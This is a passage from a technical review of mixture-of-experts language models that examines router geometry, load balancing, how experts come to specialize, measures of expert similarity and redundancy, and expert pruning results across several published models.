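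The router direction is more important than a typical direction that the expert reads, but it was the most important of the 33 in only one layer. The test is also somewhat biased toward the router direction. The router selects tokens with a large component along $r_i$, so removing that component may take away more of the input. Removing equal amounts along each direction would be a fairer test.

### Balancing and similar router vectors

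The auxiliary balancing loss affects the router differently. It averages a softmax over all $N$ experts, so every token moves every row, including those of experts that did not process it. For a batch of $B$ tokens, one token's contribution to the gradient on row $j$ is

$$\frac{N}{B}\, p_j\Big(f_j - \sum_i f_i\, p_i\Big)\, x$$

The rows of heavily used experts move away from $x$, and those of lightly used experts move towards it. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this makes the separate histories less distinct. They expect all rows to gain a common component along the average hidden state, which is nonzero, and so become more alike.

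Two 1-billion-parameter models were trained on about 50 billion tokens, one with the auxiliary loss and one with loss-free balancing. The average cosine similarity between router rows in the first, middle and last expert layers was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with loss-free balancing.

The balancing loss may not be the cause of this large difference. The coefficients in the formula above sum to zero over the experts, so under plain gradient descent the loss's updates to the rows cancel and can't give all the rows a common component. The model with the auxiliary loss also had a penalty that the loss-free model didn't, the router z-loss, $(\log\sum_j e^{z_j})^2$, which is meant to keep scores small. Its gradient on row $j$ is $2p_j\log(\sum_i e^{z_i})\,x$, and the coefficient of $x$ has the same sign for every expert, so the z-loss can push all the rows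 in one direction. The balancing loss may also contribute, because AdamW's rescaling prevents its updates from cancelling exactly. Training a model with only the z-loss would separate the two effects.

Similarity between rows doesn't necessarily harm routing either. Suppose each row is $r_i = c + d_i$, where $c$ is common to all the experts and the $d_i$ are at right angles to $c$ and to each other. A cosine similarity of 0.63 then means that the squared length of $c$ is 1.7 times that of $d_i$. But $c$ adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it changes neither the top-$k$ choice nor the softmax weights. The model with similar rows had a training perplexity of 15.09, nearly as good as the other model's 15.01.

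#### A router made of averages

If a router row mostly summarizes the tokens sent to its expert, then an explicit average should be able to replace it. Ahrac and colleagues built such a router using online K-means, a clustering method. Each expert has a centroid $c_i$, updated after every batch from the average $\bar{x}_i$ of the hidden states it received:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99\,c_i + 0.01\,\bar{x}_i$$

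The router has no learned parameters. It adds the usual loss-free bias to the cosine similarity between the token and each expert's centroid, then sends the token to the experts with the highest scores.

| Routing | Training perplexity | Perplexity on held-out web text | MaxVio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, auxiliary loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 0.526 |
| Learned, loss-free | 15.01 | 20.40 | 0.084 |
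| Centroids | 15.40 | 21.01 | 0.037 |

The centroid router balanced load best, but its training perplexity was 2.6% higher than the learned loss-free router's. The increase was concentrated on rare tokens and on tokens whose last selected expert barely outscored the next one. A centroid is an average, so it represents typical members of a cluster well but should do worse on unusual tokens and on those between clusters.

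Ahrac and colleagues conclude that tracking centroids is a substantial part of what routers learn. The small perplexity gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even a random lookup table beat a learned router in Roller and colleagues' Reddit experiments. Comparing the centroid router with a fixed table in the same model would show how much of the router's performance comes from following the hidden states.

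### How far hidden states determine routing

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick go further and argue that, because routers are linear, specialization is a property of the model's hidden states, not of its routing. In their view, similarity between hidden states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert use.

Their main result is a bound on how far the scores of two tokens can differ. Let $\Pi$ project a vector onto the $r$ directions that account for most of the variation in the hidden states. Splitting the difference between $x$ and $x'$ into the part inside those directions and the part outside gives

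$$\lVert Wx - Wx'\rVert \le \lVert W\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(x-x')\rVert + \lVert W(I-\Pi)(x-x')\rVert$$

Here $\lVert W\Pi\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. If the second term is small, two hidden states that are close in the main directions must have similar scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, hidden states differed very little outside the 1,200 main directions. Actual score differences were far below the bound, but the argument depends only on the bound shrinking as the hidden states get closer.

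So similar hidden states are sufficient but not necessary for similar scores. The 1-billion-parameter model of Ahrac and colleagues has hidden states with 1,024 dimensions and 64 routed experts per layer, so at least 960 independent directions don't affect its router's scores. Two hidden states could differ enormously along these directions and still have identical scores. Doubling the length of a hidden state also leaves the selection of experts unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' own plots of five models, which are roughly triangular, nearby hidden states have similar scores, but distant ones have either similar or different scores. They acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that tokens with different hidden states can use similar experts, which contradicts the claim of necessity.

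Similar scores also don't guarantee the same experts. If the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest scores are 1.00 and 0.99, a change of just over 0.01 in one of them swaps the two experts. The selected set is guaranteed to stay the same only if every score changes by less than half of that gap. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states and discarded the rest. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens, though some of these changes may only be neighbours trading ranks. Directions that contribute little to the overall distance between hidden states can therefore still change the lower-ranked choices.

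Tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same router scores and usually share their top expert. Specialization still depends on routing, because two routers given the same hidden states can sort them along different directions. Routing also helps shape the hidden states in later layers, since these include the outputs of earlier experts.

#### Context

The linear account does explain why routing can depend on context. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues compared the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, because the hidden state there still depends mainly on the word itself. Later layers used increasingly different experts. Passages with similar average hidden states also tended to use similar experts. A web passage and a mathematics passage had less similar hidden states than two passages from the same source, which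 would explain why routing often differs between subjects.

#### Directions that all tokens share

A second result concerns load balancing. Suppose every hidden state is a common vector $\mu$ plus an individual part $\xi$, and the individual parts average to zero. If the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and

$$\operatorname{softmax}(Wx) \approx \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \tfrac{1}{N}\big(Wx - \overline{Wx}\,\mathbf{1}\big)$$

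where $\overline{Wx}$ is the mean score over experts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Averaging over tokens cancels the individual parts. Wang and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the average softmax and even use, which then comes to about

$$\tfrac{1}{N^2}\,\big\lVert W\mu - \overline{W\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\big\rVert^2$$

This is smallest when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Balancing therefore teaches the router to ignore what all the tokens have in common and to sort them by their differences. Identical components along $\mu$ in every router row would satisfy the condition, which is another reason why similar rows need not be a problem. (Wang and colleagues suggest that this result may also help explain why balancing over small batches reduces specialization, a subject for a later section.)

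Their proof covers only a simplified balancing loss with small scores. In a real model, the router also learns to predict text, so they expect the shared direction to weaken rather than vanish. They found this weakening in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an auxiliary loss. Its hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but its router responded less to the shared direction, so the scores stayed diverse. They found no such weakening in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, which balance load without an auxiliary loss.

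That comparison is suggestive at best, because the last two models also used a different optimizer, Muon, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress. Still, we would expect the difference, because the bias $b_i$ in loss-free balancing can cancel the constant $r_i\cdot\mu$, which lets the router balance load without changing its response to $\mu$.

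#### Same problem, different experts

Even if hidden states largely determine routing, a text's topic may not be enough to predict which experts process it. Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts processed each solution in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of use and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity. The overlap was about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same problem and for one model's solutions to different problems. It was much higher for repeated solutions to one problem by one model.

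A Jaccard similarity of 60% means that two sets of equal size share three quarters of their experts. It is hard to say whether that is high, because if load were perfectly even, each set would contain 80% of the experts, and random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 67%. The comparison between conditions is more useful. It suggests that who wrote a solution affects routing about as much as which problem it solves. But all the problems are in mathematics, so the result provides little evidence about differences between subjects.

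The change in routing between prompt and answer, described earlier, is also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues compared Ling-mini's routing on pairs of prompts that asked, for example, for different concepts in the same style, or for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. Within each pair, the model used nearly the same experts to process both prompts. When it generated the answers, its routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

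Wang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20b may route the exam question and the Wimbledon passage similarly because hidden states in late layers represent what the model is about to write more than what it has just read. The model starts its reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt, often with "We need to". The routing was less similar without the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message), and they found nothing comparable in an ERNIE-4.5 model that doesn't reason before it answers. Older evidence from *OLMoE* also fits this explanation, since routing in that model's later layers depends more on the token it is about to predict than on the input token.

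### Where the first difference comes from

Geometric coupling can only amplify differences that already exist between experts. If all the selected experts produce the same output, then $E_i(x) = y$, and the gradient on $r_i$ in the earlier formula is zero. The prediction loss therefore doesn't update the router until the experts' outputs differ.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, asked how identical architectures come to differ at all. They analyzed an artificial task with $K$ clusters of data. Each input is a set of patches in random order:

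- a signal $y\alpha v_k$, where $v_k$ is a direction belonging to cluster $k$, $\alpha$ is a positive strength and $y = \pm 1$ is the label to predict
- a decoy $\epsilon\gamma v_{k'}$, which looks like the signal of another cluster but has a random sign $\epsilon$
- a marker $\beta c_k$, which identifies the cluster
- random noise.

To get the label right, a network has to use the marker to tell which of the two label-like patches holds the real signal. Chen and colleagues proved that when signals and decoys are equally strong, a network of any size that processes each patch separately and adds up the results gets at least 12.5% of cases wrong. But the task is easy within a single cluster, because only one direction matters there.

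They then proved that a mixture of small nonlinear networks, trained by a version of gradient descent, learns the whole task with almost no errors. At first, added noise helps make the router's choices almost random, and every expert receives examples from every cluster. The experts diverge during this stage because their initial weights differ. The router learns to recognize the markers and send each cluster to an expert that can handle it only after this stage.

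Nonlinearity matters in the first stage. The experts in the proof cube each neuron's input. Let $a_k = w\cdot v_k$ be a neuron's alignment with cluster $k$'s signal. The derivative of a cube is three times a square, so early in training the signal increases $a_k$ at a rate proportional to $a_k^2$. (Decoys have random signs, so they cancel out on average.) A neuron that starts with alignments of 0.2 and 0.1 to two clusters learns the first four times as fast, and its lead keeps growing. In a linear expert, the rate doesn't depend on $a_k$, so all the experts learn every signal at about the same pace and their initial differences become insignificant.

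Simulations with four clusters and eight experts agreed:

| Model | Test accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One linear network | 68.7% | – |
| One nonlinear network | 79.5% | – |
| Mixture of linear experts | 93.0% | 1.300 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.5% | 0.098 |

Dispatch entropy measures how mixed the clusters are within each expert. It is 0 if each expert receives a single cluster and about 1.39 if each receives an even mix. The linear mixture hardly separated the clusters, yet it was far more accurate than one linear network. Identical linear experts couldn't have achieved that, so these experts must have divided the work in some other way.

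In one nonlinear run with perfect accuracy, four of the eight experts each received all the examples from one cluster, and the other four received none. The proof requires more experts than clusters because random initialization determines which cluster each expert learns. With eight experts and four clusters, random assignment would leave at least one cluster without an expert in 38% of runs. Accuracy averaged 99.5% over ten runs, which suggests that later training usually fills such gaps and that initialization is somewhat less decisive in practice than in the proof.

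Chen and colleagues also tested a mixture of four ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The mixture classified the pictures no better than a single ResNet18 (95.3% and 95.5% accuracy). When the task was instead to tell whether a picture had been rotated, which made the original classes hidden clusters, the mixture scored 92.6% and the single network 88.2%. The mixture had about four times as many parameters, but that had not helped on the original task. These results support the idea that experts help most when the data contain groups that need different treatment.

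*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) extends this line of theory and finds a similar order of events. One neuron starts out better aligned with a cluster's task and begins to learn it, while the others stay stuck. The router then learns to send that cluster to the right experts. Finally, the experts are reset, which doesn't happen in ordinary language models, and retrained on their own clusters without interference from the others.

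#### Starting from the router

Experts can also differ because of the router. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained toy models to compress and reconstruct lists of numbers. Each number stands for a feature, and most are zero in any given input. The router sends each input to one expert, which has fewer dimensions than there are features. The expert therefore has to leave out some features or let them share directions, and features that share directions interfere with one another.

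In one set of models, the router's initial weights assigned each expert a single feature. After training, that feature was the only one with its own direction in the expert. When each expert started with five random features instead, only the most important one or few of them had their own directions after training.

They also trained 200 models with ten experts each, 100 with ordinary random routers and 100 in which each expert started with an assigned group of features. At least one feature had its own direction in 539 of the 1,000 experts with random routers and in 665 of the 1,000 with assigned groups. When an expert had exactly one such feature, an input containing only that feature went to that expert 67% of the time with random routers and always with assigned groups.

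Experts don't always diverge, even when diverging would reduce the error. Three models with the same tiny architecture but different initial weights had losses of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.025. The worst sent every input to one of its three experts, and the best used all three. These toy models have known, independent features, no attention and only one active expert at a time, so they are better evidence that initialization can have this effect than that it does in language models.

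Mixtral may be a larger example. *OLMoE* found little routing by subject in Mixtral and suggests this is because its developers built the experts from an existing dense model, Mistral. Experts that begin as near-copies can diverge only as they receive different tokens or different weights on the same tokens. Nobody has trained a matching Mixtral from random weights, so this explanation remains a guess.

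### When routing settles

Routing settles early, although how early depends on what counts as settled. *OLMoE* introduced a measure called router saturation. If $T_t(x)$ is the set of experts selected for a token at training step $t$, and $T_{\text{end}}(x)$ is the set selected at the end, then

$$\text{saturation}(t) = \text{average over tokens of}\ \frac{|T_t(x)\cap T_{\text{end}}(x)|}{k}$$

After 1% of pre-training, or 20 billion tokens, saturation in OLMoE's most settled layers was about 60%, meaning that a token already went to about five of its eventual eight experts. Random routing would give 12.5%. By 40% of pre-training, saturation was up to about 80%. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. The single highest-scoring expert took longer to settle than the set of eight.

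*FLAME-MoE* (2025) measured saturation in a 10.3-billion-parameter model. Saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and passed 70% in most layers by the middle of training, again sooner in deeper layers. Unlike in OLMoE, it was higher for the top expert than for the full set. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) also found early saturation in a 679-million-parameter model, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that routing stabilized early in all its models.

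*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes router assignments that are nearly random at the start of training, then go through sharp, temporary swings before reaching a more stable pattern.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grouter*, disagree that routing becomes stable. They counted the tokens that kept exactly the same set of experts from one checkpoint to the next, and found large fluctuations even after extensive training. This is a much stricter test than saturation. If each of eight experts independently has a 90% chance of staying, all eight stay only 43% of the time. Both findings can be true if a token's main experts stay the same while those near the cutoff keep changing, as the sensitivity of lower-ranked choices would suggest.

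Experts can keep diverging after routing stabilizes. Xu and colleagues randomized the router at different points in training. Doing so after 1,000 steps did little harm, but doing so later made the loss spike, so the choice of expert matters more as training goes on. They conclude that unstable routing keeps experts from specializing early on. The experts may also have learned so little at that stage that it hardly matters which one processes a token.

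*FLAME-MoE* also reports that experts' preferences for particular tokens strengthened throughout training. However, it tracked the tokens each expert most preferred at the end, and preferences for those tokens would tend to rise even if the average preference didn't change. Ahrac and colleagues found a less steady pattern in OLMoE, where the correlation between router scores and expert responses was already present at 5,000 steps but declined after 20,000, though it stayed positive. Zhou and colleagues showed with their neuron rankings that the internal organization of experts also keeps changing.

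Experts can learn well even if the router never changes. Xu and colleagues trained a small separate network to imitate the first expert layer's routing in the finished Qwen3-30B-A3B, froze it, and used it to route tokens in every layer of new models. A model with 550 million parameters reached the same validation loss with 23.3% of the usual training data. The frozen router carries information from a much larger trained model, which may account for much of the gain, but the experts still learned from the tokens they received without a router that adapted to them.

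## When similar experts are redundant

An expert is redundant if the model performs almost as well without it or with another expert in its place. Testing this directly requires rerunning the model for every expert or every pair, so researchers often measure how similar two experts are and infer redundancy from that. These measures compare different things, so two experts can look identical on one measure and unrelated on another.

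### Comparing weights and outputs

Router rows are the cheapest thing to compare, because no text has to pass through the model:

$$\cos(r_i, r_j) = \frac{r_i\cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert}$$

*GatePro* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats high similarity between two experts' router rows as a sign of functional redundancy and makes each expert compete for tokens with its most similar neighbour. This has some support, since Ahrac and colleagues found that a router row and its expert's input weights build up from the same tokens. But the row contains no information about $W^{\text{down}}$, which determines what the expert adds to the hidden state. Two experts with identical rows would therefore receive the same tokens but could still push the hidden state in opposite directions.

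The same formula works on the experts' weights, flattened into one vector per expert. But as described earlier, two experts can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, which makes their weight matrices look unrelated.

Comparing outputs avoids that problem. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs both experts on the same tokens, stores the outputs as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtracts each column's mean:

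$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of outputs have the same shape, even if one is rotated or uniformly larger. This helps when comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates have no common meaning. It is a drawback for experts in one layer because they all write to the same hidden state, where rotating an output changes its effect.

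Pairwise expert similarity, which Omi and colleagues introduced, is sensitive to rotation. It is the average cosine between two experts' outputs on the same token, taken over all pairs and then over tokens:

$$\text{PES} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E_i(x),E_j(x)\big)\right]$$

Omi and colleagues preferred this measure to ablation because it needs only one pass, whereas ablation needs a separate pass for each combination of disabled experts. That one pass runs every expert, which takes 3.6 to 4.9 times the usual computation. In models with 32 experts per layer, the lowest values they report are about 0.025 with the auxiliary balancing loss and 0.003 to 0.004 with their own method.

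A low average doesn't rule out duplicates, though. Suppose the 32 experts are 16 pairs of exact copies, and experts from different pairs have perpendicular outputs. Only 16 of the 496 possible pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0, so PES is 0.032, barely above the value with the auxiliary loss, even though half the experts are redundant. Each expert's largest cosine with any other expert would reveal the copies. PES also doesn't account for output length, and it includes tokens that the router would never send to either expert.

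The measures give conflicting results even for simple pairs of experts. The table below assumes that an expert's three matrices have equal Frobenius norms. It also includes the cosine between Jacobians, which describe how an expert's output changes with its input.

| How the second expert differs from the first | Weights | CKA | Output cosine | Jacobian cosine | Can it replace the first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
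| Same neurons in another order | about 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Output three times as large | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Output reversed | 0.33 | 1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Unrelated input weights in 99% of directions, none of which any token uses | 0.34 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | yes |

The last two pairs have almost the same weight cosine, but the experts in one pair are opposites and the experts in the other behave identically on every token.

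### Similar inputs, different Jacobians

The Jacobian of expert $i$ is the matrix $J_i(x) = \partial E_i/\partial x$. If the input changes by a small vector $\delta$, the output changes by about $J_i(x)\,\delta$. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, averages each expert's Jacobian over many tokens and compares the averages $\bar J_i$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle \bar J_i, \bar J_j\rangle}{\lVert \bar J_i\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar J_j\rVert_F}$$

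where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Liu also compares the inputs. For each expert, the five directions in which its routed hidden states vary most define a subspace. Two such subspaces form five principal angles $\theta_m$, which are all zero if the subspaces coincide and all 90° if they are perpendicular. The distance is

$$d = \Big(\sum_{m=1}^{5}\theta_m^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

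with a maximum of 3.51.

Across three layers and two sets of text, the mean Jacobian similarity was 0.03 to 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly zero in Qwen1.5-MoE. The subspace distances averaged 2.1 to 2.7. Two experts that shared two or three of the five directions completely and none of the others would be about 2.5 apart. Liu concludes that experts compute different functions on overlapping kinds of input, and warns against treating overlap between their subspaces as a reason to merge or prune them.

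The warning is sound because subspace distance doesn't depend on what an expert does with its input. If one expert doubles a set of hidden states and another reverses the same states, the distance between the experts is zero. The distance can also be zero when the inputs differ. If one expert's tokens lie along the positive half of a line and another's along the negative half, the experts have no tokens in common but their subspaces are identical.

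The near-zero Jacobian similarities are less conclusive than they look because they give every input direction equal weight. Liu also found that about 20 directions account for 80% of the variation in an expert's inputs. Two Mixtral experts could agree on all 20 and still have a Jacobian similarity of only about 0.005 if they were unrelated in the rest of the 4,096 dimensions. Weighting each direction by how much the inputs vary along it would make the test more relevant. Mixtral's values are also well above chance, since two random matrices of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.0002. Its experts therefore have a little in common, which would fit the suggestion in *OLMoE* that they began as copies of one network.

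Averages can hide similar experts here too. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (Liu, 2025) reports a mean Jacobian similarity of 0.07 in a small transformer whose router used all eight experts on every token. The standard deviation was 0.56, so many pairs must have been strongly aligned or strongly opposed. The 2026 study reports peaks of high alignment in a similar model, which the earlier mean alone would not suggest. It also found that input subspaces nearly coincided under this routing (a distance of 0.48, against 2.46 with two experts per token), which is unsurprising because every expert received every token.

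### Coherent overlap

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, studied the common idea that a token's experts complement one another, with the first covering its main directions and the others covering what is left. They summarized each expert's inputs by a 128-dimensional subspace and measured distance by

$$d_{\text{ch}} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{128}\sum_m \sin^2\theta_m\Big)^{1/2}$$

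which runs from 0 to 1. To judge whether a distance is large, they divided it by the variation within an expert:

$$\text{separation index} = \frac{\text{average distance between two experts' subspaces}}{\text{average distance from an expert's subspace to those of its local neighbourhoods}}$$

Across three layers in each of six models, the index ranged from 0.78 to 1.06. An expert's subspace is thus about as far from other experts' subspaces as from those of small neighbourhoods of its own tokens. The index may be somewhat too low, because each neighbourhood's 128 directions come from only 256 tokens, which adds noise that inflates the denominator. But the raw distances also show overlap. In OLMoE, they correspond to an average squared cosine of 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 for random subspaces.

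Overlapping experts aren't interchangeable when judged by how much of a token's hidden state their subspaces leave unexplained. In every model and layer, the subspaces of substitute experts with similar loads left between 1% and 90% more unexplained than those of the token's actual experts.

#### Crossing experts with contexts

To test whether experts complement each other, Tian and colleagues ranked a token's selected experts by router score and treated the higher-ranked ones as the context for the next. Let $\rho(P)$ be the share of the hidden state's squared length outside the combined subspaces of the experts in $P$. The novelty of a candidate expert $c$ is the fraction of this remainder that it explains:

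$$q(c\mid P) = \frac{\rho(P)-\rho(P\cup\{c\})}{\rho(P)}$$

They computed it for two candidates, the selected expert $s$ and the highest-scoring unselected expert $r$, in two contexts, the actual one $S$ and a substitute $W$ of the same size. If experts are chosen to complement one another, the selected expert's advantage should be larger in its actual context, which would make this difference positive:

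$$D = \big[q(s\mid S)-q(r\mid S)\big]-\big[q(s\mid W)-q(r\mid W)\big]$$

It was negative in all 39 combinations of model, layer and rank tested in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. For the second expert in OLMoE's layer 4, for example, the selected candidate explained 5.7 percentage points more of the remainder than its rival when the actual first expert came before it, but 15.4 points more when a substitute did. The selected expert was always the better candidate, but its actual partners had already explained much of what it could add.

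Most of this effect may come from how much the context leaves unexplained. When Tian and colleagues kept only cases where the actual and substitute contexts left very similar amounts unexplained, the difference for that OLMoE example shrank from −0.097 to −0.012. Only about 8% of the OLMoE and Mixtral cases met this condition.

The crossed design is valuable because a simpler comparison gives the wrong answer. Every expert after the first looked worse than its substitute when the researchers replaced the candidate and its context together, but better when they held the context fixed.

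#### Whether overlapping experts help

*Variational Inference, Entropy, and Orthogonality* (2026) argues instead that correlated experts are a failure. Once a layer has used one of two correlated experts, what remains of the target is nearly perpendicular to the other, so the other can add little. Tian and colleagues agree that later experts cover few new input directions, but found that they can still improve predictions.

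In one experiment, a layer was run with only a token's highest-ranked experts, and then the next expert was added. The addition reduced the prediction error in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Lower-ranked experts usually helped less. In OLMoE's layer 16, adding the second expert lowered the error by 0.091 and adding the eighth by 0.003. The evidence is weak for DeepSeek-MoE, where only 4 of 15 additions clearly helped.

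Such additions don't show that the experts compute different things. A model trained to run eight experts may do badly with one simply because the layer's output is too small. An exact copy of the first expert might then help too, so adding a copy would be a good control.

Tian and colleagues also trained small models from scratch. Some had four experts and used one per token, while others had eight half-width experts and used two per token. The two designs used almost the same amount of computation, and the eight-expert design had an error about 0.10 lower with each of three random seeds. But choosing two of eight experts allows 28 combinations instead of four, so the gain may come from the wider choice of combinations.

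### What removal can establish

Ablation measures the loss directly, but a small loss has two possible causes. If expert $j$ replaces expert $i$, the layer's output changes by about

$$p_i E_i(x) - p'_j E_j(x)$$

where $p'_j$ is the replacement's routing weight. This is small if the two outputs match, and also if both are close to zero. Silencing expert $i$ without a replacement distinguishes the cases, because it does harm only if the expert contributes something.

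To show that two experts are redundant because they are similar, one should send one expert's tokens to the other and compare the loss with the loss from sending them to a randomly chosen expert. If the random expert does equally well, similarity doesn't explain why one of the pair can replace the other.

A large loss from removing an expert doesn't prove specialization either, because the expert could be one that is necessary for every kind of text, such as a super expert. As with the standing committee, the right comparison is the loss from removing another expert that is used equally on the same text.

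#### DeepSeekMoE's missing controls

Dai and colleagues used neither control in the 2024 test described earlier, in which barring each token's highest-scoring routed experts harmed their model more than a conventional one. The fractions they barred were fairly well matched, since their model uses 7 of 63 routed experts on a token (11%) and the conventional one uses 2 of 16 (13%).

But barring the best experts also forces the model to use combinations that were rare in training, and a model that adds up seven outputs may depend more on the common combinations. The test also pools all kinds of text, so it can't show whether the experts are specialists.

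The same model looked robust in another of their experiments. When they kept the top experts but ran only four routed experts instead of seven, the model's error was still comparable to that of a conventional model with the same number of parameters (1.867). A token's lowest-ranked experts were evidently much less important than its highest-ranked ones.

#### Whether the identity of an expert matters

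*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* includes an uninformative random control. The paper's models have about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer, each a single neuron that reads one direction and writes another. Blocking one expert associated with time reduced the probability of time words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking a geographic expert reduced the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect.

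These models use at most 12 experts per token in a layer, so the router would almost never have selected the random expert anyway. For the same reason, blocking the experts labelled for numbers and for connecting words changed almost nothing.

Blocking the time expert along with up to 99 of its nearest neighbours caused no more loss than blocking it alone. If those neighbours had been doing its work when it was blocked, blocking them too should have increased the loss. So at least in this case, experts with similar router vectors were not serving as backups.

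Rewriting the geographic expert's output vector reduced the probability of place names by 46% on geographic prompts and had no effect on other prompts, which is some further evidence that an expert's identity matters. The study's comparison of routing designs suggests that many ways of dividing the work among experts may perform equally well before training. However, a trained model depends on the division it has learned. It is unclear whether this holds for experts with hundreds of neurons.

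### Pruning half the experts

Pruning tests redundancy on a larger scale. Developers delete experts to save memory, which matters because experts make up 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in a model such as Qwen3.5-122B. A common score, REAP, averages the length of what an expert adds over the set $X_i$ of tokens it receives:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x\in X_i} p_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

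and deletes the experts with the lowest scores. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, extend this to pairs. For tokens that use both experts, they average the product

$$p_i(x)\,p_j(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert$$

and avoid deleting two experts that are often large together. At high pruning rates, their method beat REAP in every test on agentic coding (where a model works through a programming task in many steps), by 2.8 points on average.

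Neither score measures similarity. The product of two lengths is the same whether the outputs are parallel, perpendicular or opposite, so it doesn't support Tseng and colleagues' description of high-scoring pairs as cooperative. These methods succeed by finding experts that contribute little, which need not be duplicates. Merging experts tends to work less well than pruning them. In one test in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the full model scored 98%. With 48 experts left per layer, it scored 94% after pruning with REAP, 28% after merging, and 5% when the experts to keep were chosen at random.

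#### Which tasks survive

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half of the experts in two models, using statistics from text that was 70% coding and 30% general. Scores on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, depended heavily on the choice of experts:

| Experts kept | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Half, by REAP | 89.6% | 76.2% |
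| Half, by total routing weight | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Half, by importance for code relative to general text | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Half, at random | 31.1% | 9.1% |

Half of the experts are nearly dispensable for this kind of coding, but it matters which half, since the random control shows that experts are not interchangeable. The best criterion for choosing them also differs between the two models, and *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) similarly found no score that was best across models and types of text.

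Which half of the experts can be deleted depends on the task. In Qwen, deleting the half chosen by REAP raised perplexity by 2% on code and by 131% on general chat. It also lowered the score on MBPP+, a second set of Python problems, from 77% to 73%. Deleting these experts hurt chat much more than code, so they were causally specialized as a group.

Yet keeping the experts most specific to code was disastrous, and in Qwen it was worse than a random choice. Writing code evidently depends on experts that also serve everything else, and a score based on relative importance discards them. (Perplexity alone would have been misleading here. The randomly pruned Qwen had a lower perplexity on code than the full model.)

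Jha also tried to measure each expert's causal importance by disabling random halves of the experts 2,000 times, then the opposite halves on the same text. The lists of the 64 most important experts per layer from two independent parts of the data shared 16.7 experts, when chance would give 16. The effect of any one expert was too small to detect this way. After heavier pruning, the problems the model failed were ones where it had relied on the deleted experts only slightly more than on the problems it solved, so the damage seems to be a general loss of capacity.

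Pruning with broader data can appear to affect all subjects similarly. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed about half of gpt-oss-20b's experts before performance fell below the original, with a similar pattern in every subject. Pruning based on statistics from English text alone also preserved performance in six other languages, although it worked less well when few experts remained. Salim and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be a property of the architecture, but acknowledge that general data favour general experts. The unpruned model also scored only 56% on MMLU, while some pruned versions reached about 61%. Since removing experts improved the score, the test may not have used all of the full model's abilities.

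Redundancy may also be better judged by neuron than by expert, because an expert that contributes little overall can still contain neurons that matter for a particular subject. Zhou and colleagues pruned individual neurons, keeping those important to each kind of text regardless of which expert they were in. With 75% of neurons left, six models retained on average 91% to 98% of their original performance. On GLM-4.7-Flash, their method beat REAP, which prunes whole experts, by 2.9 points over eleven tasks and better balanced factual question answering with text generation.

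## Forms of collapse, and what load balancing does to specialization

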